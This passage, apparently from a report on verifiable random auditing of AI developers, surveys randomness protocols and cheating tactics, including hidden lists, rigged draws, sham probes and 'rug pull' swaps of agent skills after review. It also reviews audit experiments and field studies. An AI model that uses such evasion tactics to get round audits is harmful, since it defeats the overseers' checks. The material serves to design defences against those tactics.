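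Ten tosses give a number from 0 to 1,023, and a developer that probes whenever the number is below 614 probes about 60% of the time. If the developer plays Alice and the auditor plays Bob, the developer learns the draw immediately, and the auditor learns it only when the developer reveals its numbers. The auditor can choose between a light review and a full audit before the reveal and check the draw afterwards. The developer in the running example needs this secrecy because its loss can't fall below 2 if it publishes the draws in advance. But other people have to trust that the developer and the auditor didn't agree on the result.

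A *randomness beacon* removes that worry by publishing a fresh random value at fixed times. NIST's prototype posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST signs each value and includes a hash of the previous one, so it couldn't rewrite an old value without detection, but it could still learn a value before publishing it. The network behind NoCherry, run by the League of Entropy, spreads this trust over many operators, and nobody can predict a value unless a threshold number of them collude. Kelsey and colleagues describe a way to combine two beacons in which each operator commits to part of its next value before seeing the other's, so the result is sound if either operator is honest.

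A plain beacon reveals the draw to the auditor and the developer at the same time. This works for a list of finished runs, but not for a developer that wants to hide the draw until the auditor has chosen its review. NIST describes a refinement in which *S* also commits the user to a secret value that goes into the seed, so that only the user can compute the draw. The user later reveals the secret or gives a *zero-knowledge proof* that it used the secret correctly, without disclosing it. NIST suggests this as a defence against a dishonest beacon, but it would also let the developer hide the draw from the auditor. The developer would need the same timetable for every release, because a two-week pause before shipping would otherwise reveal a probe.

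Only the holder of a secret key can compute the output of a *verifiable random function*, but anyone with the public key can check it (*Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, 2026). *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI auditing, uses such a function to pick the auditors.

A developer that holds the key could keep its draws secret and prove them later, but it could also compute them in advance. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that anyone who influences the input can try many and submit the most favourable. If each release had a 60% chance of being probed, a developer that used the release's hash as the input could keep changing a meaningless byte until it found a version that escaped the probe, which would take 2.5 attempts on average. Adding a beacon value to the input prevents this if the value is published after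 the developer has fixed its key and its release.

Yeoh and colleagues also object that if everyone behind a beacon is corrupt, users have no proof that its values are fresh. Their alternative draws randomness from a quantum computer and records the exchange on a blockchain.

### Dice in election audits

In a *risk-limiting audit*, election officials recount a random sample of paper ballots to check the reported winner. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2024 General Election* (2024), officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting. They published the 20-digit result and entered it into open-source software that selected the ballots, so anyone could rerun the selection.

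Other states do much the same. In Georgia, twenty participants each rolled one die in May 2026 (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*). In Pennsylvania, ten state employees took turns rolling dice on a livestream that November (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*). Texas also livestreamed dice rolls for its first audit under a 2021 law (Houston Public Media, 2026, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*). Brazil has used public lotteries to choose municipalities for audit.

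Dice are easy to understand, but watching a throw doesn't prove that it was fair. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, points out that someone skilled at sleight of hand could swap a die or make one side sticky in plain view. The paper proposes that each participant roll 50 digits in private and bring them in a sealed envelope. A computer then combines all the digits into a seed, which is unpredictable as long as at least one participant is honest.

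Having each person supply one digit gives much weaker protection. If 19 of 20 people could control their dice, the honest person's roll would leave only ten possible seeds. In a 5% audit, about 60% of the cheats' possible choices of digits would keep a given item out of all ten resulting samples, so they could easily find a choice that protected it. A developer could adopt the stronger version with little effort by inviting its auditor, a customer and a critic to bring envelopes.

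Officials must also commit to the results before the throw. For its June 2026 audit, Georgia released a file of vote tallies that people could check against a hash an official had posted publicly as the audit began, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

The sources of randomness compare as follows.

| Source | Who could rig the draw | Who learns the draw, and when |
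|---|---|---|
| Joint coin toss | Developer and auditor together | Developer at once, auditor when the developer reveals its numbers |
| Beacon | Its operator, or enough of its operators together | Everyone, when the value appears |
| Beacon with a committed secret | Beacon and developer together | Developer when the value appears, others when it reveals the secret |
| Verifiable random function alone | Developer, by trying inputs | Developer in advance, others when it publishes the proof |
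| Public dice | Whoever can control the throws | Everyone, at the throw |

All of these protocols except a verifiable random function used alone can keep the draw unknown until the developer has finalized the item. Only the coin toss and the beacon with a committed secret can then also hide the draw from the auditor.

### Ways to cheat, and the remedies

A developer can leave its worst items off the list that the auditor samples from. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the proof covers only the items the developer committed to. The auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as billing records, deployment logs or consecutive run numbers. It can pick runs at random from those records and check that each one is on the developer's list. If one run in twenty is missing from the list, checking 60 runs will find at least one missing run about 95% of the time. The same records also expose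 padding, where a developer adds trivial runs to its list to make the real ones less likely to be drawn. Adding 1,000 trivial runs to a list of 1,000 real ones would halve the share of the sample that falls on real runs.

A subtler way to cheat is to try many lists. The developer secretly registers several versions of the same list, perhaps with the items reordered or with new salts, and shows only the one whose sample looks best. With ten bad items among the 1,000 and a 5% sample, a single list gives a clean sample 60% of the time, but at least one of five lists does so 99% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with one bad item and a 5% sample, the penalty must be at least 19 times the gain from cheating to deter it. By the same formula, five hidden attempts raise that to about 3.2 million times.

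To stop a developer from registering more than one list, NoCherry has both sides agree in advance on a name, such as "agent runs, September 2026". An honest server accepts only one list under each name. The auditor chooses the servers beforehand and requires a receipt from every one, so a single honest server is enough to block a second list. The developer could still register under other names or signing keys, so the auditor must also tie the key to an accountable company.

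Someone who can choose among random values can bias a draw, just as someone who can choose among lists can. In a test, a list reached three servers up to three seconds apart. If a new random value came out in between, the servers disagreed about which value to use. NoCherry prevents this by having the developer sign the round number, and the servers never disagreed in 807 accepted submissions. For users who can't publish their plan in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default time of noon UTC, preferably on the first of the month, so that nobody can search for a convenient value.

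The developer may also abandon a draw it dislikes. It sees the sample before the auditor has any receipt, so it could blame a server failure and start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor check the servers directly. If any server holds a list under the agreed name, the developer must complete that audit or fail it. This rule is harsh on a developer that suffers a real failure. In tests of the better of two ways to set the round number, 126 of 140 submissions reached all three servers in time, and the other 14 failed when the researchers deliberately spread the arrivals by 2.5 to 3 seconds. A developer can avoid most such failures by using a random value due an hour later.

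Blum's protocol has a similar problem, since Alice might claim that Bob never sent his guess. Blum has both sides sign their messages so that a judge can force them to finish. When several people build a random number by each revealing a share, the last one can see the result before revealing and withhold their share if they dislike it. Requiring each person to put down a deposit, which they lose if they withhold their share, makes this expensive.

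A developer could learn the draw early by persuading a server to accept its list after the random value is public and record an earlier time. The server's signature proves only that the server claimed that time, not that the time is correct. Here too, one honest server among those the auditor requires is enough to prevent the fraud. The random value could also leak from inside the beacon, which a committed secret or a second beacon guards against. The developer's own staff could exploit a draw made before a release is finished, so the developer should register the hash of each finished release before drawing for it.

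### Tying the audited system to the running one

The developer could still replace the system after a fair draw and a thorough probe. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, study this problem for *skills*, packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load. In what they call a *rug pull*, a skill's author submits a harmless version for review and changes it after approval. Their system, SIGIL, keeps a tamper-evident record of the approved version. Each time an agent loads a skill, a program checks it against that record and blocks it if the two don't match. In tests with 1,079 published skills, SIGIL scored 100% against tampering on the user's own device and 95.1% against rug pulls, and the local check took less than half a millisecond.

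These results assume that the attacker can't replace the checking program. An AI developer under audit usually runs its own servers, so it could change the program along with the model. The auditor would then need stronger evidence of what is running. *IMMACULATE* describes two options. Secure hardware is fast but requires the auditor to trust it, while zero-knowledge proofs give stronger guarantees but require much more computation.

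The developer also has to hash everything that shapes the system's behaviour. A hash of the model's weights alone would stay the same if the developer changed the system prompt, added a tool or weakened a safety filter. Any of these changes creates a new release, which should enter a new draw under a 60% policy.

### Fair selection and careful work

Even a perfect proof of selection gives the auditor no evidence about the quality of the probe, because the developer could run a sham probe on every selected release and still complete the public record.

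The auditor can reduce this risk by repeating some of the developer's reviews. Suppose the developer has reviewed 50 runs and half of the reviews were shams. If a second draw picks five of the 50 reviews for the auditor to repeat, at least one of the five will be a sham about 97% of the time. The auditor still has to recognise the sham, which is difficult because an honest red team can also miss a serious flaw.

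The developer could commit to the hash of each probe report on the day the testers finish it, so that nobody can soften the findings later. But a hash doesn't force the developer to fix what the testers found. The developer could prove that release 14 was chosen at random, publish an honest report of a dangerous flaw in it, and still ship it unchanged.

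## Laboratory experiments and simulations

A provably fair draw helps the developer only if the auditor responds to it. Economists have studied how people respond to commitments in laboratory games where one player moves first and another sees the move imperfectly or not at all. Recent simulations use programmed firms instead of people to study when audits happen and where developers put their safety work.

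### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim that slight noise in what the follower sees destroys the leader's advantage. In their 1998 working paper, the leader chooses S or C, and the follower gets a signal of that choice before also choosing S or C. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in German marks.

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
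| **Leader: S** | 4.80 / 2.40 | 1.60 / 0.80 |
| **Leader: C** | 6.40 / 3.20 | 3.20 / 4.80 |

In the running example, S corresponds to the leader running a probe and C to skipping it. The leader earns more from C whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader's choice. With a perfect signal, a rational leader chooses S and earns 4.80. If the signal has any noise, both players choose C in the only equilibrium where neither randomises, and the leader earns 3.20.

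This is in one respect a harder test of commitment than the running example, where the auditor gains when the developer reliably probes. Here, the follower earns only 2.40 when both players choose S, compared with 4.80 when both choose C.

Huck and Müller recruited 120 economics students and split them into three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The signal of the leader's choice was always right in one group, right 99% of the time in another, and right 90% of the time in the third. Students played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy games, the leader put a note of the real choice inside an envelope, and a numbered chip from an urn determined whether the signal on the outside would be true. The follower read the signal, chose, and then opened the envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the 90% signal.

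| Signal accuracy | Leaders choosing S in round 1 | In round 5 | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | – |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | – |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | – |
| 90%, longer session | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, no leader chooses S. Inexperienced leaders moved partly towards that prediction when the signal was poor, but most returned to S within a few rounds. The two who still chose C at the end of the longer session said it felt less risky because it avoided the lowest payoff of 1.60. Huck and Müller (2000) studied four versions of the game and also found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

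The drop from 15 to 14 with a perfect signal probably has little to do with commitment. Huck and Müller thought the students had understood the game by the second round and were getting bored. Only three of the 23 choices of C in that group followed a bad experience with S.

### Why the advantage survived

The followers mostly believed the signals. After a signal of S, they chose C about 8% of the time, compared with 10% when they saw the leader's real choice. After a signal of C, they chose C in 88 of 102 cases, by a count from the working paper's tables. Leaders learned that followers usually responded to a signal of S by choosing S.

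This is simpler than the behaviour in the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defended, where a follower who gets a 99% accurate C signal should choose C only about half the time. The leaders' choices in the final rounds were statistically compatible with that equilibrium, but there were too few C signals by then to tell whether followers were randomising in the right proportions.

Believing the signal works well in the running example too. Suppose the auditor gets a 99% accurate report of whether the developer probed a release, and believes it. The developer then loses 2.05 on average by probing and 4.95 by skipping, so it always probes. The auditor wastes a full audit on one release in a hundred, for an average loss of 0.03. Reacting to those mistaken reports is imperfectly rational, but it keeps the developer probing, much as imperfect rationality restores the value of commitment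 in *The Fragility of Commitment*.

Unlike an auditor, however, the students knew exactly how accurate the signal was and opened the envelope after every round. An auditor may never find out whether a probe took place, so it can't learn from experience how far to trust the developer's reports. The experiment is therefore better evidence about settings where the auditor soon learns the truth, for example by regularly repeating some of the developer's tests.

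### When the follower may not look

The followers in Huck and Müller's experiment got their signal for free, but an auditor has to spend staff time to look. John Morgan and Felix Várdy studied observation costs in a laboratory experiment in 2004. In theory, even a tiny cost can remove the leader's advantage, because a follower who is certain of the leader's move won't pay to see it.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, doubt that this certainty exists outside the theory, because people are rarely sure how rational someone else is or what that person wants. A follower with even a slight doubt will pay something to see what the leader did, if the answer could change the follower's own choice. The leader can therefore still gain from commitment.

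In their example, the follower sees the leader's action with probability *p* rather than at a cost, and the leader doesn't know whether the follower is looking. With their payoffs, if *p* is at least 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which the leader always takes the committing action. If *p* is 2/3 or less, there is one in which the leader never takes it.

The threshold is lower in the running example. The developer gains 2 by skipping a probe, but if the auditor finds out, a full audit replaces a light review and the developer loses 5. Probing is therefore better for the developer when the chance of the auditor finding out exceeds 40%. If the auditor could reliably check an unpredictable half of all releases before choosing its review, the developer would probe every release.

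In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) ran experiments in which two firms chose how much to produce, and the follower either saw the leader's quantity perfectly or saw nothing. As the theory predicts, leaders had a larger advantage when followers were more likely to see the leader's quantity. Followers who saw nothing tried to predict that quantity and responded optimally to their prediction.

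### Followers who punish greed

The leaders in that experiment did not exploit the first move as fully as the theory allowed. When a leader tried to exploit it, followers produced slightly more than was best for themselves, which also reduced the leader's profit. Müller and colleagues suggest that followers regarded equal outputs as fair and punished leaders who departed from them. Leaders responded by being less aggressive.

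A developer that announces the lowest rate that works could provoke a similar reaction. At a rate of 0.51, an auditor that resents how little it gains can do a full audit anyway, which lowers its own payoff by only 0.06 and the developer's by 5. At a rate of 0.6, retaliating lowers the auditor's payoff by ten times as much, which gives the developer another reason to keep the rate some margin above the threshold.

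It is hard to infer from these experiments how strongly professional auditors would react. Professional auditors answer to employers or regulators, and may have less freedom to act on resentment than participants playing for their own money. But they often deal with the same developer for years, so a costly full audit now might get them a better policy later.

### Promises and actions

All these leaders chose an action without announcing a policy in words. Experiments on leadership in groups come closer to an announcement. In a preregistered study (corresponding author Nithammer), participants could appoint a leader, who then contributed before the others to a public good, which benefits the whole group, including members who contribute nothing.

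Leaders who promised fairness were more likely to behave fairly, and followers tended to appoint people who wrote explicitly about fairness and efficiency. But when followers decided how much to contribute, they relied mainly on the leader's own contribution and less on what the leader had written.

The running example assumes that this link between promises and behaviour doesn't exist. If people who promise to do something are more likely to do it, the auditor learns something from a promise even without a penalty for breaking it. But the managers who have to keep a company's promise didn't make it and may face a launch deadline, so evidence about individuals is only weak evidence about companies.

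None of these studies separates the effect of announcing a probability from the effect of being bound by it. An experiment could do so by playing the running example under three rules:

- **Bound:** the leader announces a 60% policy, and software carries out every draw.
- **Free:** the leader announces the same policy and then chooses whether to follow it.
- **Silent:** the leader announces nothing.

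Purely self-interested players would lose 1.2 / 2.4 under the bound rule and 5 / 3 under the free and silent rules. If followers believed free announcements and leaders ignored them, the losses under the free rule would be 0 / 6. The difference between the free and silent results would measure the effect of the announcement alone.

Such an experiment can be small. If followers chose the light review 70% of the time under one rule and 40% under another, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would need about 33 followers per rule, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

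### Secret dates in a simulated audit

Simulations can cover years of audits in seconds, but the programmer must decide how the firms behave. Burnat and Davidson simulate a firm that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. The true value starts at 0.5 and drifts slightly between rounds. In the main comparison, the auditor picks four rounds at random and compares the reported figures with the true values. If the report covers 1,000 people, the auditor flags any discrepancy above about 0.031. Dishonest firms overstate the figure by 0.05, so an audit always catches this kind of false report.

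The results below cover 30 runs each. The last column gives the average number of rounds that pass before detection.

| What the firm knows and does | Runs detected | Rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the dates and misreports in the other eight rounds | None | – |
| Doesn't know the dates and misreports every time | All | 1.3 |
| Guesses four dates and misreports in the other eight rounds | All | 2.1 |

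The auditor chooses the dates at random in every case, so the difference comes from keeping them secret. Once the firm knows the dates, a random schedule is no better than a fixed one.

Here the auditor leads and the firm follows. When a developer leads, the follower is the team that builds the release, so the result supports hiding the random draw from that team but not from the auditor.

The two firms that don't know the dates are also easy to catch because they misreport so often. A more cautious firm would have better odds of avoiding detection, which can be calculated from the number of ways to pick four rounds out of 12.

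| False reports in 12 rounds | Chance that all four audits miss them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The guessing firm escapes only if all four of its guesses are right. It has a 1 in 495 chance of this, so its failure to escape in any of the 30 runs is unsurprising. A firm that needs just one false report, perhaps in the round before a major launch, will usually get away with it even when the audit dates are secret.

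Whether that firm would take the risk depends on its gain from misreporting and its penalty if caught, and the benchmark specifies neither. Suppose each false report is worth 1 to the firm, and it pays a single fine if any audit catches it. A fine above 3 makes one false report unprofitable. If the firm can keep misreporting after it is caught, as in the benchmark, the fine must exceed 12 to deter it from misreporting in every round.

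### Thin evidence and false alarms

Secret audit dates don't help if the reports contain too little evidence to test. In another of Burnat and Davidson's scenarios, the firm bases its report on 100 people instead of 1,000. The auditor allows for more random error in a smaller sample, so the smallest discrepancy it flags rises from about 0.031 to 0.098. The overstatement of 0.05 passes every audit, whether the auditor checks once, every third round or in four rounds picked at random. A sham probe could escape a random audit in a similar way.

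A rule that every report must cover at least 500 people catches this firm at its first audit, but it also flags honest firms with fewer than 500 people to report on. A comparable rule for AI developers might set a minimum number of hours for each probe, which would similarly burden developers of small systems.

Burnat and Davidson also test an auditor that starts with two scheduled audits and checks every later round if it finds a discrepancy above 0.04. Against a firm that always misreports, this policy takes eight audits and leaves four false reports unaudited, while checking every third round takes four audits and leaves eight unaudited. A firm that knows the two starting dates can report honestly on both and never trigger the extra checks. An auditor that adds checks after finding a discrepancy therefore still needs some of its initial checks to be unpredictable.

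More audits also mean more false alarms. When honest reports contained ordinary sampling error, the auditor wrongly flagged at least one of them in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs with four audits. A stricter threshold that adjusted for the number of audits cut this to at most 6.5%. It also slowed the detection of firms that picked the most flattering of five noisy estimates each round. With an audit every third round, the average delay before detection rose from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

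This trade-off matters for any policy enforced by large fines or a lost deposit. An honest developer will be reluctant to sign up if it has nearly a one in five chance of being falsely accused over six years, but a threshold that protects honest developers also gives dishonest ones more time before they are caught.

Burnat and Davidson acknowledge the benchmark's limits. The firms follow scripts, have no payoffs and cannot learn, so the results describe neither best responses nor an equilibrium. The auditor knows the true value exactly, which no auditor of AI developers does. The data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose values such as the overstatement of 0.05 to trigger the mechanisms under study. The benchmark can show that a particular tactic fails against a particular policy, but it doesn't estimate how often real firms use such tactics or what they would try next.

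### Announced priorities and where safety work goes

The scripted firms respond to announced dates. An auditor can also announce which kinds of harm it will watch most closely, and a developer may then shift its safety work towards those harms. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, also by Burnat and Davidson, models the developer as minimising a cost function, so its reaction follows from its incentives.

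The auditor in this model sees only statistics protected by *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random noise so that changing any one person's record hardly affects the published result. A fixed privacy budget limits the total accuracy available to the auditor. The auditor divides this budget, and its capacity to investigate what the statistics reveal, among several categories of harm. The developer sees both allocations before choosing how much effort to put into reducing each kind of harm.

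In the paper's worked example, three categories start with a harm of 1 each. The first matters three times as much to society as either of the others. If the auditor gives category *j* a share π of its investigations and an amount ε of the privacy budget, the category's visibility is

η = π(1 − e^(−ε)).

The developer's effort *m* in a category lowers the remaining harm to e^(−*m*) and costs *m*²/2. The developer weights harm by η, its visibility to the auditor, and minimises the sum of η e^(−*m*) + *m*²/2 over the three categories. Its best effort in each category satisfies *m* e^*m* = η, so it works harder where harm is more visible.

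The paper compares an auditor that treats all three categories equally with one that gives the most important category 60% of its investigations and 80% of its privacy budget.

| | Equal attention | Attention to the important category |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility, important category | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Visibility, each other category | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Effort, important category | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Effort, each other category | 0.18 | 0.05 |
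| Remaining harm, important category | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Remaining harm, each other category | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The paper evaluates these policies by their *observability gap*, which is the sum over all categories of the remaining harm multiplied by the category's importance and by 1 − η. Shifting attention lowers the gap by about 17%, from 3.31 to 2.74.

However, the harm falls much less than the gap. Weighted by importance, it drops from 4.19 to 3.97, or about 5%. Without the weights, it rises by about 3%, because the developer neglects the two categories that the auditor barely watches. Much of the 17% reduction therefore comes from watching the remaining harm more closely instead of reducing it. The policy also depends on accurate weights. If the auditor misjudged which category mattered most, announcing its priorities would draw the developer's effort away from the most important harm.

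The paper then tests a method that improves the auditor's allocation in small steps, recalculating the developer's response at each one. Compared with equal attention, it reduces the observability gap by 5–14% when all categories matter equally and by 20–44% when some matter more than others. These figures are averages over 50 random seeds and exclude the tightest privacy budget, where all the tested policies performed about equally well.

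A more demanding baseline is an auditor that allocates attention in proportion to each category's importance. When the categories differ in importance, the method's gap is 13–20% smaller than this auditor's. This difference is the part of the gain that comes from anticipating how the developer will react.

These figures depend on the assumptions that the developer calculates its best response exactly, sees the auditor's priorities and can't tamper with the statistics. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond to announced priorities in this way. A developer might not know how much harm a month of safety work would prevent, or might set its priorities for other reasons, such as customer complaints. In either case, an auditor that planned for a perfectly strategic developer could move attention away from a category and gain nothing.

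## Field studies of publicly drawn audits

Several governments have announced random audits to people who stood to lose a job, a contract or a factory's power supply, and then carried them out. In nearly all these cases, the announcer is a government that audits others and can punish them, whereas the developer in the running example announces a policy for its own work and hopes an outsider will relax. The field studies are therefore better evidence about how audited parties respond to an announcement they believe than about whether an auditor would believe a developer's announcement.

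### Brazil's lottery of municipalities

In March 2003 Brazil's federal audit agency began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) describes the process. The agency used the machinery of a popular national money lottery, and television stations broadcast the results. By July 2010 it had held 33 rounds, drawing 60 municipalities in each of the recent ones. Auditors arrived within a week of the draw and stayed for about two weeks. They examined federal money that the town had received over the previous two to three years, so a mayor who heard the result could tidy the paperwork but not change how the town had spent the money. The auditors earned no bonus for finding irregularities. Their reports went to prosecutors, local legislatures and the press.

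Litschig and Zamboni worked with the agency to test the effect of changing the announced audit rate. In May 2009 the agency publicly drew 120 municipalities, announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to their mayors. These municipalities faced a 25% chance of an audit, compared with about 5% a year elsewhere. In May 2010 the agency audited 30 of the 120 as promised, along with 30 other municipalities for comparison. The table also includes 60 comparison municipalities that the agency had audited two months earlier.

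| Measure | Level at about 5% risk | Change at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing | 18% | Down about 10 points |
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | Down about 15 points |
| The same, where officials could restrict who bid | 37% | Down about 19 points |
| The same, in open auctions | 20% | No clear change |
| Households that health workers visited less than monthly | 50% | No clear change |
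| Households receiving the wrong cash benefit for their income | 14% | No clear change |

The purchases took place before the auditors came, so the fall in corruption reflects the announcement. Litschig and Zamboni can't separate the effect of the higher audit risk from the effect of getting a letter from the audit agency, though they expect the latter to be far smaller. They found little local press coverage of the 2009 draw, so the mayors may have learned about it from the letter.

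They attribute the uneven results to differences in the evidence an audit produces and the penalty that can follow. Officials must document every step of a purchase, and those convicted of rigging one can go to prison. Health workers who miss their shifts risk only their jobs, and an auditor can't prove much against them with only patients' complaints. Most families on cash benefits were already following the rules, probably because neighbours and programme staff can easily see how many children a household has. The health estimates are imprecise, however. For the monthly visits, the data are compatible with anything from a 21-point fall to a 21-point rise.

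The audits covered only certain federal funds, so some corruption may have moved to other funds or a later year. Mayors may also have avoided funds that auditors were more likely to examine. *Estimating the nature of political corruption* (Ramos, 2018) finds that mayors in Brazil who faced a higher audit probability asked for less infrastructure funding. A development team could similarly relabel a release as a minor update to keep it out of the draw.

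### After the auditors have left

Every eligible Brazilian municipality was subject to the same announced audit lottery, but only some had been audited, so researchers can measure the effect of an audit beyond that of the announcement. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) find in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduces later corruption by 8% and raises the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. Their data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so the lottery drew some municipalities more than once.

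Avis and colleagues fitted a model to these data and attribute most of the reduction to officials perceiving a greater threat of consequences other than losing an election. Officials had been able to watch the draws on television for years, but apparently they still learned something about the consequences when auditors came to their own town.

The effect of an audit can also fade. Litschig and Zamboni describe a study from Puerto Rico, where towns can foresee when their audits will come. Publishing an audit shortly before an election, rather than shortly after, reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run. In later audits, the two groups of towns were equally corrupt.

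### Indonesian roads and the threat of certainty

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. A computer selected 283 of the villages, where villagers learned at a planning meeting before construction that an audit was certain. The agency confirmed this by letter about two months later. During construction, it audited one randomly chosen village in each of the selected subdistricts, mainly to show that the threat was real. After construction, it audited all 283.

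After construction ended but before the final audits, a separate team of engineers dug samples from each road, asked local suppliers about prices and interviewed workers about wages. They used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. About 28% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with about 19% in villages that expected an audit. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction are eight or nine percentage points, but one that compares only similar groups of subdistricts is 4.8 points and is not statistically significant.

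Villages that had received an early audit did no better than those still waiting for theirs. Olken concludes that the threat of an audit, rather than any corrections the auditors imposed, reduced the missing spending. The working version of *Monitoring Corruption* also attributes the reduction to announcing the higher audit probability, and finds that the reduction was large enough to make the audits cost-effective.

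Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money could still go unaccounted for because audits rarely led to punishment. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The estimated missing share fell to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report read aloud at a public meeting. Project officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check.

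The experiment raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, so it doesn't show how villages would have responded to a 60% chance. It does suggest that carrying out a few of the promised checks early, where the people concerned can see them, is an inexpensive way to make an announcement more believable. A developer could let its auditor watch the first probe the draw selects. This would show that the developer can run a real probe, but not that it will run the later ones.

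### Letters to taxpayers

Tax authorities can test announcements cheaply by sending letters at random and comparing the returns. In the 1990s Joel Slemrod and colleagues studied a trial in Minnesota, where the state told randomly chosen taxpayers that it would examine their returns closely. Among people with low and middle incomes, those who got the letter reported more income than those who didn't. Among people with the highest incomes, those who got the letter reported less, possibly because they treated the return as an opening bid in a negotiation.

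A Danish trial that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011 tested both audits and announcements. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 people. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in the sample, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that it would audit half of those who got the letter. Both the earlier audits and the letters raised self-reported income, and letters announcing a certain audit raised it more than letters announcing a one-in-two chance. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that employers and banks reported directly, where people had little chance to cheat.

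In Uruguay, Marcelo Bergolo and colleagues sent firms letters that stated different audit probabilities. Firms paid more tax after receiving a letter about audits, but a higher stated probability did not increase the response. Some people evidently react to being reminded of audits and ignore the probability. An auditor whose job is to compare policies would probably pay more attention to the rate, but this result is a reason not to assume that readers of an announcement will calculate a best response from it.

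### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

The field trial whose setting most resembles the relationship between an AI developer and its auditor took place in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to file a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

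In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the system produced little reliable information. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

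An auditor of AI systems could apply the same price test. If a developer pays much less for its probes than careful work would cost, some of the probes are probably shams.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. For a random half of them, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
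- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The rate was public, but the visits came unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

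The central pool was money raised for the study, so the plants couldn't withhold an auditor's pay, and nobody whose work was under review could save money by cancelling the checks. Wagner and Knoepfle recommend separating the decision to run checks from paying for them in this way, though the arrangement lasted only two years.

### False reports before and after

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, whose auditors had no warning. The figures below compare the auditors' readings with the repeats. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine several of the trial's estimates.

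| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Assigned, centrally paid and spot-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeats | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the repeats | 19% | 14% |

Auditors who invented a figure usually chose one just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), presumably because it complied without looking suspiciously low. At the plants that chose their own auditors, 7% of the reported particle readings exceeded the limit, compared with 59% of the repeat readings.

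The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, at least a third of the reassuring readings were false. Under the new one, the gap between the two sources implies that at least about 8% were. A change that large can reverse an auditor's best response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that relying on a false report costs an auditor 10 and a full audit costs it 3. Relying on the old reports would cost 3.4 on average, so the auditor would do a full audit every time. Relying on the new ones would cost about 0.8, so it could do a light review instead. The reform didn't end false reporting, though, because far more particle readings still fell just under the limit in the reports than in the repeat readings.

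The improvement didn't come merely from attracting better auditors, because the same firms reported differently depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone would check their readings. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that those from the reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

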